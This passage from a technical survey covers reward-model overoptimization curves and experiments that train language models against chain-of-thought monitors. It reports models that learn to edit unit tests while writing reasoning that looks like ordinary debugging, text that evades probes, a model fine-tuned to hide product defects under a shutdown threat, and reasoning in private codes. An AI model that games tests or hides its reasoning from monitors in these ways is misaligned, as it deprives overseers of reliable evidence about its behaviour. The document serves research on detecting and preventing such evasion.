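Loss through shift happens when the policy moves, for reasons unrelated to the monitor, to behaviour that the monitor's builders had no examples of. Wong and colleagues may have seen this when they trained a model to write biographies. Their probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. If shift is the cause, a control run with the same task but no monitor in the reward should show a similar loss. In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, most monitors got slightly worse in the control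 runs, so the researchers subtracted that amount before attributing the rest to training against a monitor.

In learned obfuscation, the policy changes the evidence the monitor sees because doing so lowers the monitor's score. If this is happening, the monitor's performance should drop more when its score is part of the reward than when it isn't, and the new way of hacking should be absent or very rare in the starting model's responses.

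A control run doesn't always separate the last two cleanly. Anwar and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems where any negative answer earned full reward. Even with no monitor in the reward, the models learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give an answer that exploited the loophole. Adding the monitor to the reward made this worse. So obfuscation can develop without any pressure to deceive a monitor, and the control run shows only how much that pressure adds.

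Probes allow a more direct test. A probe's score depends on both the text and the activations the text produces, so Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the starting model and the trained one. If the probe misses a hack even on the starting model's activations, the text itself evades the probe, which they call semantic evasion. If the score drops only on the trained model's activations, the model's internal representations have changed. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the representations changed only after hacking had become common. This test can't show whether the starting model already wrote text that evades the probe, so identifying selection still requires a sample from that model.

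If a monitor misses misbehaviour in a chain of thought, a developer can try another monitor. Baker and colleagues point out that if any monitor can predict the misbehaviour from the reasoning, the reasoning still contains the evidence. If every monitor fails, the evidence may be gone, or the developer may not have found the right monitor. Anwar and colleagues divide a monitor's own errors into information gaps, where it misjudges what the model will do next, and elicitation errors, where it would misjudge the output even if it knew the output. They expect elicitation errors to account for most of these errors for now, and a more capable monitor or more computation should reduce them.

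However, a second monitor may share the weaknesses of the monitor used in the reward. When Wong and colleagues trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%.

### Sudden and gradual failure

A developer who checks a monitor periodically can see a gradual decline and stop, but if the monitor fails suddenly, a good result at one checkpoint is only weak evidence that it will still work at the next.

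Goodhart's law allows for both gradual and sudden failure. In the regressional kind, the gap between proxy and goal widens smoothly as selection gets stronger. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a version of the extremal kind in which the relationship between proxy and goal changes at a boundary. Its example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. No number of readings in lighter winds can reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal failures in general are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change.

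The same failure can also look sudden by one criterion and gradual by another. In the earlier example of open and silent hacks, recall collapsed in a single round, while unflagged hacking rose over five rounds. A developer tracking recall would have had no warning, but one tracking unflagged hacking could have stopped after the second round, when the rate was 6%.

Averages can make a sudden failure look gradual. If ten runs each collapse within a few steps but at different times, their average declines gradually. Anwar and colleagues average three runs and smooth the result, so their curves can't show how abrupt the change was in any single run. An average over tasks can also hide a failure confined to a few of them. OpenAI's team penalized a model for mentioning three particular topics in its reasoning, and Guan and colleagues found a loss in only one of 13 evaluations.

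The evidence so far leans towards gradual decline, but it is thin. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that monitors usually lost accuracy over time, in a few dozen runs of one model on one task. Baker and colleagues leave open whether obfuscation in broader training would appear everywhere at once or at different rates in different tasks. Early signs of failure may also appear inside the model. Wong and colleagues built a probe from examples of the exact hack they wanted to prevent, and it suppressed hacking even in runs that had not supplied those examples. But in those runs, the probe's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the starting model's.

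### The cost of one missed case

How much loss is acceptable depends on what happens when the monitor misses something. Let c be the harm from a caught cheat and m the harm from a missed one. In the invented example, the average harm per response is 0.38c + 0.02m before training and 0.01c + 0.19m afterwards. Training reduces the average harm only if m is less than about 2.2 times c.

If nobody acts on the monitor's flags, caught and missed cheats do equal harm, and halving the amount of cheating halves the harm. But if a caught cheat takes a minute to rerun and a missed one leads to an hour of debugging, training raises the average time lost per response from 1.6 minutes to 11.4, about a sevenfold increase.

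For severe harms, the total number of misses matters more than the average harm. One unflagged case per 100,000 responses would mean ten misses a day for a system that answers a million requests daily. Guan and colleagues argue that recall matters most in safety-critical uses, as long as false alarms stay manageable. Wong and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking when hacks outnumbered correct solutions or correctness collapsed. That threshold works for comparing training methods, but it would be far too lenient for deciding whether a model that might sabotage code is safe to release.

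## Overoptimization curves for reward models

The most detailed measurements of a turning point come from reward models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues chose a gold measure they could query thousands of times, optimized policies against weaker proxies, and plotted the gold score against how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Many later studies of overoptimization use this design, and some also reuse the fitted formulas.

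### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as their gold standard. The policy generated pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the team labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

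They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

On average, the gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts followed this pattern much less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to one proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment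 doesn't capture errors of this kind, where the gold measure itself differs from what people want.

### The two curves and their turning points

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues use its square root, d = √KL, to measure how far the policy has moved. The average gold score R then follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

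Roughly, α describes how much the gold score gains per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. Each method has its own fitted α and β, and this β is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty.

At the turning point the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

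(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold score, but by the formula it is the distance at which that score occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of d² = 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws.

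| d | KL (nats) | n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The peak is broad. A developer who stops anywhere between 6 and 22,000 draws gets at least three quarters of the best possible gain. If the harm from going too far is no worse than a slightly lower score, a developer loses little by stopping early, and finding the exact turning point isn't very important.

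With the same two numbers, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e³, or a KL of about 403 nats. This can't be meaningfully compared with the 4 nats for best-of-n, because in practice the two methods have different coefficients. But the reinforcement learning turning point is far more sensitive to errors in the fit, because it depends exponentially on the coefficients. If the true β is 10% higher than the estimate, the best-of-n turning point drops from 4 nats to 3.3, and the reinforcement learning one from 403 to 195. A developer who relied on the estimate would then train to about twice the KL at which the gold score peaks.

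The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at the start, so it can't be right near there. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without this flaw, but one extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra coefficient. They chose both formulas for their fit to the data, though they suspect deeper theoretical reasons behind them.

### Predicting beyond the data

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is good evidence for the formula, because they could not have fitted it to results they hadn't seen. However, the 60-fold increase in n raised d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test was a smaller extrapolation than it appears.

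They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the lower-KL part of the data and extrapolating to the rest. This was a weaker test, because they had chosen the formula after experimenting with the full set of curves.

They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line extrapolated poorly, and their other fits underestimated the score at high KL. A reliable formula would be useful because the proxy score is the one number a developer always has during training, and a departure from the predicted curve might serve as a warning.

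### What moves the turning point

Larger proxy reward models were harder to overoptimize. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for all proxies, so only β depended on size. For example, if α stays at 1 and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4, the gold score peaks at 20 nats instead of 7.4, nearly three times the KL distance, but the peak score rises by only about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79.

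More data also helped, but the coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times over made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They call this evidence very preliminary because they tested only two policy sizes.

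A KL penalty acted like early stopping, but it also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. PPO itself discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. This also slowed the growth of KL, apparently with less overoptimization than the KL penalty, and the team did not know why.

Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Each round contributes R(d/k), so the total is

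$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

Setting the slope to zero again shows that the turning point moves to k times the distance, so two rounds would allow four times the KL. The team calculated this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail for large k, when each round becomes very short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also points out that the usual comparison of average proxy and gold scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. The paper compares the whole distributions of scores instead.

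### Which Goodhart effects the curves capture

Gao and colleagues connect their coefficients to the four kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, is reflected in α. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of distance while α is 1, a third of the apparent gain is noise. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes's rule to work out how far to discount a high score. A uniform discount would give the developer more realistic expectations, but it wouldn't change which response scores highest.

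Normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score falls, because with such noise true quality always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. The β term, which captures this effect, shrinks smoothly as proxies get larger, and they interpret this as larger proxies coping better with unfamiliar responses. Taken literally, the β term means that enough optimization causes unlimited harm.

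A different kind of noise, with heavy tails (unusually frequent large errors), could explain some of the fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang trace the strong form of Goodhart's law to such errors. In this form, a higher proxy score goes with lower true quality among the top-scoring responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL penalty may not help when the errors are this heavy-tailed, because a policy can reach an arbitrarily high penalized score while its true quality stays about where it started. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, the best policy under a KL penalty does improve true quality, and the possible improvement has no upper limit. Whether a KL penalty protects the developer therefore depends on rare, large errors, which a small test set will probably miss.

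Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these data, because in both cases the proxy score would rise without a matching gain in the gold score.

The data include no cases of adversarial Goodhart, where the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues think it may come with abrupt changes, in which case curves from weaker models could look reliable until they stop applying.

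### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The main extension of this work concerns direct alignment algorithms, which skip the reward model and train the policy on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The policy then defines an implicit reward,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

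where β is now the weight on the KL penalty. Since training never queries a separate proxy, it isn't obvious that overoptimization should occur at all.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven KL penalty weights each. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased under all three methods. Many runs with a weak KL constraint did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

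The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest did better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the weak effect of policy size in the 2022 experiments because under direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. So the data support using √KL as the distance, but they don't show which formula is right. The choice matters for extrapolation because the two curves fall at different speeds after the peak. Neither can hold indefinitely, because a win rate can't drop below zero. *RePO* (2025) instead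 measures distance by the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, which avoids computing KL.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the finite set of comparisons, which leaves the policy free to do almost anything on responses the data don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first response over the second and the other favouring the second over the first. Any policy that makes the first two equally likely then minimises the training loss. This includes a policy that gives each of them half the probability and one that always picks the third, which appears in neither comparison. In a small simulated environment, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences missing from the data.

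The usual training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had no clear relationship with the win rate. Long summaries were part of the problem, since these methods tend to exaggerate any preference for length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline.

### Replications and exceptions

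Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general shape of the 2022 curves with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. With best-of-n, the decline was hard to see until they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, which is about how often human labellers disagree. Their largest n was 12,500, or 8.4 nats. A developer with clean labels and a similar compute budget could easily end the experiment too soon and conclude that a proxy never breaks.

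They also tested ways to prevent the decline. A KL penalty prevented it only at a weight as high as 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold score. Training five proxies and using the lowest of their scores prevented the decline in best-of-n. In PPO, this method also needed a KL penalty, but a small weight of 0.01 was enough.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192, mainly to find how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. It also proves, for a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, that the gain can't exceed √2 standard deviations per unit of d. This fits the early part of the curve, where the gold score rises in proportion to d. The proof uses an ideal proxy that gives each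 response its expected gold score given the comparison data. Optimizing such a proxy harder may stop raising the expected gold score, but it can't lower it. Limited data alone therefore doesn't force a decline; the proxy also has to be overconfident about responses it has little data on.

The pattern also appears with rubric rewards, a newer kind of reward in which a judge model checks a response against a list of criteria. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points, which puts the final gold score at about 28%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These results are plotted against training steps, so they confirm the rise and fall but can't be used to test the formulas.

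Evidence on policy size is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge. A panel of stronger judges scored the larger policies higher, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes, which agrees with the 2022 finding. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, although the lowest rate in any setting was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better of two rewards.

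In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), larger policies' gold scores peaked much earlier in some runs. Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges, and took a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold measure. When the judge in the reward reasoned before giving its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold scores. The earlier peaks don't directly contradict the 2022 result, which concerned KL rather than steps, and Raychev and colleagues don't claim a KL law or a safe limit.

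A reward model's performance on a held-out test set does not reliably show how well it will withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and training data. If that held generally, developers could judge robustness from an ordinary test set. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxy with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed test set, but judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. One judge also worked better as a reward partway through its training,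 when its test accuracy was 79.2%, than later, when it was 82.3%.

This reversal warrants caution. The two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, and the gold judge was itself verdict-only. In a small check, another learned judge preferred the policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one high-scoring run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, so a high gold score didn't rule out a fairly obvious failure.

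*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) looks for test sets that track overoptimization. It recommends comparing many good and bad responses from a variety of models, using pairs that differ in little except correctness. However, test sets that tracked overoptimization extremely closely were worse at predicting some aspects of downstream performance, so the paper advises against making close tracking the only goal.

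Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n never causes a decline. The paper also cites an analysis of best-of-n by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore can't assume that a gold score that drops early was ever going to improve, or that one that rises will fit a formula with a single peak.

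A legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026) may be a case of early decline. The policy learned to avoid committing to an answer, which raised its proxy score. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007 nats. With three checkpoints, the paper doesn't fit a curve.

Those KL values are probably averages per token. They would be alarming if they applied to whole responses, but the √(KL/2) bound would then limit how far accuracy could change. A policy at 0.007 nats could differ from the starting policy by at most 6 percentage points in how often it answers correctly, and a policy at 0.0009 nats by about 2. Accuracy could therefore have fallen by at most 8 points between the two checkpoints, about half the drop that the paper reports. Chance could account for part of the difference on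 so few questions, but it is more likely that the training software logged a per-token average. For a 500-token answer, 0.007 nats per token comes to about 3.6 nats.

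## Training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought

The curves for reward models depend on a gold measure that researchers can query as often as they like. The nearest equivalent for a safety monitor is a coding experiment that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They made a chain-of-thought monitor part of the reward and counted cheating separately. They didn't fit a curve, but they could see roughly when the monitor's flags stopped matching the model's cheating. They had also used a similar monitor only to observe another model, which gives an idea of how well such monitors work when no model has trained against them.

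### Observing only

The observed model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. During training it learned two hacks that worked in nearly every coding task. One ended the test run early, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Baker and colleagues compared two monitors, both GPT-4o with a prompt. One received only the model's actions and final output, while the other also received the chain of thought. Once the team knew about the two hacks, they could find cases of them with a simple text search and calculate each monitor's recall.

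| What the monitor received | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, output and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The 95% applies only to two hacks that the team had already identified, so it is weak evidence about hacks that nobody had found. The text search also doesn't give a false-positive rate. About 77% of the flags from the monitor that read the chain of thought matched one of the two hacks, but some of the other 23% were probably correct, because the monitor's prompt asked for any kind of test-rigging. By reading flagged samples, the team did find hacks that worked only on particular problems, such as placeholder code where the tests checked little.

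### Adding the monitor to the reward

For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues gave a less advanced model the same kind of coding task and rewarded it for making all the unit tests pass. The prompt told the model not to edit the tests, but they deliberately left it able to do so, a form of cheating they could detect automatically. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits in place but failed at least one after they reverted those edits.

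This check misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code, so the cheating rates it gives are lower bounds. The team read through samples and found that the model learned to edit the tests more easily than it learned any other hack, which made the check good enough for this experiment.

The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought because Baker and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. They acknowledge that hacks this simple succeeded only because the monitor didn't see the model's actions. A monitor that saw the edits to the tests would have been much harder to fool this way.

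They first trained a baseline model on the test results alone. As training went on, the model cheated more and more, and it wrote down its plan to cheat more often. This raised the monitor's recall to close to 100% by halfway through training, even though the monitor never changed.

A second model earned reward only if its solution passed all the tests and the monitor didn't flag its reasoning, so there was no penalty weight to tune. Throughout training, this model wrote more honest solutions than the baseline and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall on that cheating fell to nearly zero. Typically, the reasoning looked like ordinary debugging, and the model then changed a test to make it pass. According to OpenAI, the penalty didn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

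The baseline model behaved worse, but the monitor's flags would have revealed the problem, and a developer could then have removed the opportunity to edit tests. The monitor had almost nothing to flag in the second model, so a developer could have done less about its behavior.

### The split a quarter of the way through

A developer can also use the same monitor as a filter, without training against it. To compare the two uses, Baker and colleagues had each model generate up to 32 solutions to a task, stopping when the monitor accepted one. They then checked whether the accepted solution cheated.

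Early in training, both models cheated at the same low rate in their accepted solutions, but the model trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly, so training against the monitor was better than filtering with it. About 25% of the way through training, the rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly for the model trained against the monitor but stayed low for the baseline.

Although the baseline's rate was low, midway through training often none of its 32 attempts at a task passed the monitor. If the monitor flags 90% of a model's solutions to a task, all 32 will fail only about 3% of the time. For all 32 to fail half the time, it has to flag about 98%. So on many tasks the baseline was almost always planning to cheat, and the developer would notice because the filter returned nothing. The model trained against the monitor could always produce an accepted solution, and filtering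 barely changed its results.

The 25% figure marks where training against the monitor started to let through more cheating than filtering did. It isn't a turning point of the kind found for reward models. Even after that point, the model trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly than the baseline, so a developer who cared only about honest solutions would have had no reason to stop at 25%.

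Baker and colleagues could find where the monitor's scores diverged from the model's behavior only because they could revert the edits to the tests. Without that check, a developer would have seen a model that passed its tests and rarely triggered the monitor, just as a successfully trained model would. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained three models against a monitor that measures how early the reasoning settles on an answer, changing only the random seed. The final hacking rates were 16%, 88% and 94%, but the median monitor score was zero in all three runs.

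Reverting changes works for this hack because a computer can undo an edit to a test and run the test again. When a model writes subtly wrong code that happens to pass, there is no such edit to undo. Baker and colleagues say a check that worked across all environments would have let them stop training early and get a more capable model that was just as safe. They doubt that developers will have such a check as tasks get more complex, which is part of why they suggest leaving the chain of thought out of the reward.

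It isn't clear how well the result carries over to more complicated hacks. A model can change one test without planning it in writing, but it may need to write out its reasoning for a harder hack, which would give the monitor evidence to find. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

### Pressure from rewarding outputs

Whether reasoning stays informative depends on more than the amount of pressure from a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters in three main settings, first rewarding only the output and then adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward. The settings included the small coding task in which hacking fell for about 400 steps before it returned, and the mathematics problems where any negative answer earned full reward.

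In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It earned reward whenever the translation compiled, even if the translation was a trivial statement unrelated to the original. A separate language model judged whether each translation was faithful, but that judgement was not part of the training reward.

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, obfuscation developed even when the monitor was not part of the reward, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the monitor to the reward slowed the spread of hacking on both tasks but reduced the monitor's accuracy further. On the coding task, obfuscation appeared only when the monitor was part of the reward.

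*Monitorability Is Trainable* offers an explanation. Training shapes the chain of thought to help the model produce outputs that earn reward, but a monitor uses it to predict whether the output is bad. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the text will be useful for both purposes. On the mathematics task, a negative answer earned full reward regardless of the reasoning, so the model had no incentive to make its reasoning agree with its answer.

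The mathematics task was also unusually favourable to hacking. Anwar and colleagues kept only questions that a separate 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly at most 10% of the time, and they hinted at the loophole in the prompt. The experiment shows that rewarding outputs can be enough to cause obfuscation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

Rewarding a model for brevity can also remove evidence from its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but did not see it become a problem. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, to answer science questions correctly with less reasoning. The median chain of thought shrank from 886 tokens to 256, and accuracy stayed at about 45%. A language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 1. The rating for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained fell from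 0.89 to 0.74, but the rating for how easy it was to follow barely changed, which could make the missing steps easy to overlook.

Obfuscation can arise without any reward. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Reilly Haskins, Bilal Chughtai and Joshua Engels that used a customer-support model for a fictional company. The researchers fine-tuned the model on documents describing a policy of hiding product defects. They then added documents describing a chain-of-thought monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detects reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning.

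The resulting model denied known defects in about 76% of cases and avoided acknowledging them in its reasoning. The monitor's accuracy fell from 98% to 73%. The 73% figure overstates how useful the monitor still was, because only about 40% of all test responses were deceptive, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored about 60%.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise treats a badly specified reward as a cause of lost monitorability separate from direct pressure by a monitor. A developer setting a limit on optimization pressure therefore can't assume that the monitor will keep working at a penalty weight of zero. The monitor may already have lost some of its recall before the developer adds it to the reward.

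### Rewarding informative reasoning

Training may also be able to keep reasoning informative, rather than make it less so. Anwar and colleagues added a term to the reward based on the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. This mutual information measures how much reading the chain of thought reduces our uncertainty about the output when we already know the prompt.

To estimate it, they sampled 16 responses to the same prompt. For response i, with prompt x, chain of thought z_i and output o_i, the estimate is

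$$\hat{I}_i = \ln \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right).$$

The first term is the log probability of the output after its own chain of thought. The second is the log of its average probability after all 16. Suppose the model would produce a particular hack with probability 0.9 after the reasoning that actually came before it, but with probability 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.15, and the estimate is ln(0.9/0.15), or 1.79 nats. If the hack has probability 0.9 whatever the reasoning says, the estimate is zero. (In training, they also divide by the length of the output and cap the reward.)

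The method needs no labels for good and bad behaviour, so a developer can use it without knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect. But a chain of thought can carry information about the output that has nothing to do with misbehaviour. For example, one that only decides on variable names still makes the code more predictable. Anwar and colleagues prove that the information a chain of thought carries about the output splits into information about the monitored property, which is the only part that helps the monitor, and everything else.

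They also prove an upper limit on how much reading the chain of thought can help a monitor. If the chain of thought carries I nats of information about the monitored property, an ideal monitor that reads it can be at most √(2I) more accurate than an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain much less, for example because it fails to extract this information from the reasoning.

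Adding the new term worked well on two of the three tasks, even with the monitor still in the reward. On the coding task, the model unlearned hacking during training, and on the mathematics task hacking never took hold. On the Lean task, the new term reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

In one mathematics problem, about how much of a snowball remains after melting, the correct answer was one fifth. The models trained with and without the new term both reasoned their way to one half. The model trained without the term then answered −50, while the model trained with it answered one half. The reasoning was wrong in both cases, but a monitor could use the second model's reasoning to predict its answer.

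Anwar and colleagues compared this label-free method with directly rewarding reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict, which requires knowing the right verdict for every response. On the coding and mathematics tasks, both methods reached about the same monitor accuracy by the end of training.

The estimate might also serve as a warning sign for developers who have no gold measure. When the reward included the monitor but not the estimate, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together on the coding task, with an average correlation of 0.84 over moving windows of training. The correlation was 0.48 on the mathematics task and only 0.08 on the Lean task, so a developer couldn't rely on the estimate everywhere. Once the reward included the estimate, the correlation dropped to 0.19 on the coding task and −0.12 on the mathematics task. Anwar and colleagues see this as a good sign,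 because the reasoning stayed informative regardless of the monitor. But it means that a developer who trains on the estimate can't also use it as a warning sign.

The method has other drawbacks. Training can exploit errors in the estimate, so it needs extra constraints to remain stable. It also tends to make reasoning longer. Because the estimate uses the model's own probabilities, reasoning in a private code would score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal evidence of this, though current models are not very good at reasoning in such codes.

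### Restoring monitorability

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, from October 2026, tests whether the same idea can repair a model that already hides its hacking. The researchers trained the coding model with the 86.3% hacking rate further, to make its reasoning informative. In this stage they used no test results, behaviour labels or monitor scores, and they focused on the least informative chains of thought.

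They also tried limiting how far the model's outputs could drift from the starting model's, given the same prompt and chain of thought. Without this limit, the model could make its reasoning more informative by giving ordinary phrases new private meanings. They measured the drift with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios between new and old probabilities, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithms of those ratios. A very large increase in the probability of one output therefore counts for much more under chi-squared.

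The table gives averages over three runs without the constraint and five with it. The last two rows are approximate because they are products of averages.

| | Obfuscating model | Restored, no constraint | Restored, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that hack | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that pass all tests | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Recall on hacks | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
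| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Unflagged hacks per 100 solutions | 85 | 5 | 17 |
| False alarms per 100 solutions | 0.4 | 18 | 3 |

Training without the constraint left the fewest unflagged hacks but damaged the model. About 69% of its solutions failed even the visible tests, compared with 25% under the constraint and 2.5% at the start of training. About a quarter of the monitor's flags were correct, compared with nearly four in five under the constraint. Results also varied a lot between the runs without the constraint, with a standard error of 12 percentage points on the share of solutions that passed all tests. The constrained version is clearly better for a developer who wants a working coding model, although its monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

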